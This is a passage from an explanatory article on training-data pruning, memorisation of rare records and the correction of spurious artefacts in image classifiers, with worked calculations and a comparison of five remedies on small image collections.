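One method, Dynamic Uncertainty, keeps the records on which a network's confidence varies most during training. It had arguably the best average accuracy in two of the tests. But when it reduced CIFAR-100 to 10% of its size, it removed some classes entirely. A network trained on the remaining records can't learn to recognise those classes, but losing a few of the 100 barely lowers its average accuracy.

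This does not directly contradict Mulchandani and Kim. One method in the comparison uses the same difficulty score as theirs but removes the easiest records, and its bias was relatively low. Vysogorets and colleagues mainly studied whole classes, whereas an artefact usually affects groups within a class. Pruning an equal share of each class would prevent a class from disappearing but would not protect a rare kind of animal within it.

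Their own method decides how many records each class should keep, based on the error rate in that class, and then removes records at random within it. A small calculation explains why the class sizes matter. Suppose a model separates two equally common classes by one cut-off on a single measurement. The first class has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the second has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The cut-off with the lowest average error misclassifies 4.8% of the first class and 12.1% of the second. The two error rates are equal at:

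$$t=\frac{\mu_0\sigma_1+\mu_1\sigma_0}{\sigma_0+\sigma_1}=\frac{-1+0.5}{1.5}\approx-0.33$$

Both classes then have an error rate of 9.1%. Ordinary training finds this cut-off if the class sizes are in the ratio σ₀/σ₁, so the developer can reach it by randomly discarding half of the first class. The worst class's error rate falls by three percentage points, while the average error rises from about 8.5% to 9.1%.

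Removing the most typical records of each class does not have this effect, even if it leaves the classes in the same ratio, because the records near the cut-off, which determine where it should go, are unchanged.

### The case for keeping rare records

The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman has made the main theoretical argument for memorising unusual records. Many kinds of data have a long tail, meaning that many rare subgroups together make up a large share of all cases. A training set may contain only one record from such a subgroup. If the other records give no clue to its label, the model has to memorise that record to get future cases from the subgroup right.

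The difficulty is that a one-off oddity looks the same as a rare but real subgroup. A calculation shows why memorising both can still be worthwhile. Suppose 80% of patients are ordinary. Another 10% belong to 100 rare subgroups, each with one patient in 1,000. The last 10% are oddities of 100,000 kinds, each with one patient in a million. In a collection of 1,000 patients, the expected number of rare subgroups that appear exactly once is:

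$$100\times1000\times0.001\times0.999^{999}\approx 36.8$$

The same formula gives about 99.9 kinds of oddity that appear once. The collection therefore has about 137 patients who resemble nobody else in it, and almost three-quarters of them will not help with predictions about anyone else.

Suppose the model gets every rare case wrong unless it has memorised one of the same kind. Deleting all 137 records then adds errors on 36.8 × 0.1%, or about 3.7%, of future patients. Deleting 137 records at random adds errors on only about 0.5%, because most of them come from ordinary patients. The unusual records are therefore worth keeping as a group, even though most are useless individually.

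The argument depends on how long the tail is. If all the unusual records were oddities, memorising them would bring almost no benefit. If most had wrong labels, memorising them could do harm.

Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested this argument on image collections in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. Their memorisation score for a record is:

$$\mathrm{mem}(i)=\Pr(\text{right on } i \mid \text{trained with } i)-\Pr(\text{right on } i \mid \text{trained without } i)$$

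A score near 1 means that networks get the record right only if they have trained on it. To estimate the scores, Feldman and Zhang trained thousands of networks on random subsets of the data. They then removed the high-scoring records and trained new networks. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, this lowered test accuracy more than removing the same number of records at random.

The random control makes this good evidence that some memorised records are useful. How much they would help on new data is less clear, because some of the most helpful training pictures in CIFAR-100 were near-duplicates of test pictures. The training and test pictures also came from the same collections, so a memorised record could help by sharing an artefact with a test picture, and this would count as a benefit in the experiment.

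### When removal helps and when it harms

Removing a record can help if it carries an artefact but do harm if it is the only example of a real subgroup, and both can be true of the same record.

Suppose ten training X-rays of ill patients have a scanner's letter in the corner. Among the next 10,000 patients, 200 healthy ones also have the letter on their X-rays. The model flags 80 of them as ill, but would flag only ten if the ten X-rays were removed from the training data. Now suppose those ten are also the only training X-rays of children. The next 10,000 patients include 100 ill children, and the model misses ten of them if the X-rays are kept and 60 if they are removed.

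| The ten X-rays | False alarms avoided | Extra misses | Change in total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, ordinary adults | 70 | 0 | 70 fewer |
| Letter, the only children | 70 | 50 | 20 fewer |
| No letter, the only children | 0 | 50 | 50 more |

Removing the X-rays reduces the number of errors in the second row, but it does more harm than good if missing an ill child is over 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer who knows about the letter would do better to keep the X-rays and blank out that corner on every X-ray in the collection. Blanking it on only the ten would replace the letter with another artefact, the blank corner.

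If nobody knows about the letter, a difficulty score can't tell these rows apart, since the model may find an X-ray hard just because it shows a child. The developer can train one model with the ten X-rays and one without, then compare the two models on new patients, including children and healthy people from the hospital that uses the scanner. A shop should likewise keep and flag the records from a promotion week, because more promotions will come.

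### Five remedies compared on small collections

Delzer and Bender compared five remedies under the same conditions, but not Just Train Twice or pruning. They trained one network on each of nine small image sets. Eight of the sets had 800 training and 200 validation pictures, with as few as eight training and two validation pictures in the smallest groups. The artefacts included a watermark on faces and the colour cast of a hospital's microscope slides.

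Besides Group DRO and retraining the last layer, they tested three methods based on explanations of the network. P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to the artefact and removes that direction. RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to it. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) edits each picture until the network's answer changes. If a teacher judges that the true class has not changed, the edited picture joins the training set with its original label, as an example that conflicts with the spurious correlation.

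The table shows averages over the nine sets, calculated from the published results with correct group labels.

| Method | Mean accuracy over groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last layer retrained | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD did best, but Bender is one of its inventors, and it had the advantage of information that no other method had. Its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on a balanced version of the data. CFKD also failed on one set of cancer slides, where worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%, and Delzer and Bender could not find out why.

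The conditions put the two older methods at a disadvantage. On eight of the sets, retraining the last layer used only 32 pictures from the original training data, and the network usually classified these pictures perfectly before retraining. On the ninth set, which had 93 training pictures in its smallest group, the method raised mean accuracy over the groups from 72.5% to 82.7%, second only to CFKD. Developers normally use Group DRO from the start of training, but here it had to correct a network that had already memorised most of the exceptions.

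With so few conflicting examples, it was also hard to choose between versions of a method. A network that gets only 30% of a group right has a 9% chance of being right on both of the group's validation pictures. If a developer tries 50 such versions and their results are independent, on average four or five will appear perfect. This problem affected the ClArC methods most, because they have many settings to tune.

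Delzer and Bender also repeated the trials with group labels from SpRAy, the method that clusters heat maps. It produced no usable labels for four of the nine sets. On one set of faces, it assigned 30 pictures to a group that should have had ten, and only six of the 30 belonged there. On one set of cancer slides, it grouped pictures by an artefact nobody had planned to test, a black bar that appeared only on healthy tissue, instead of by the hospital's colour cast.
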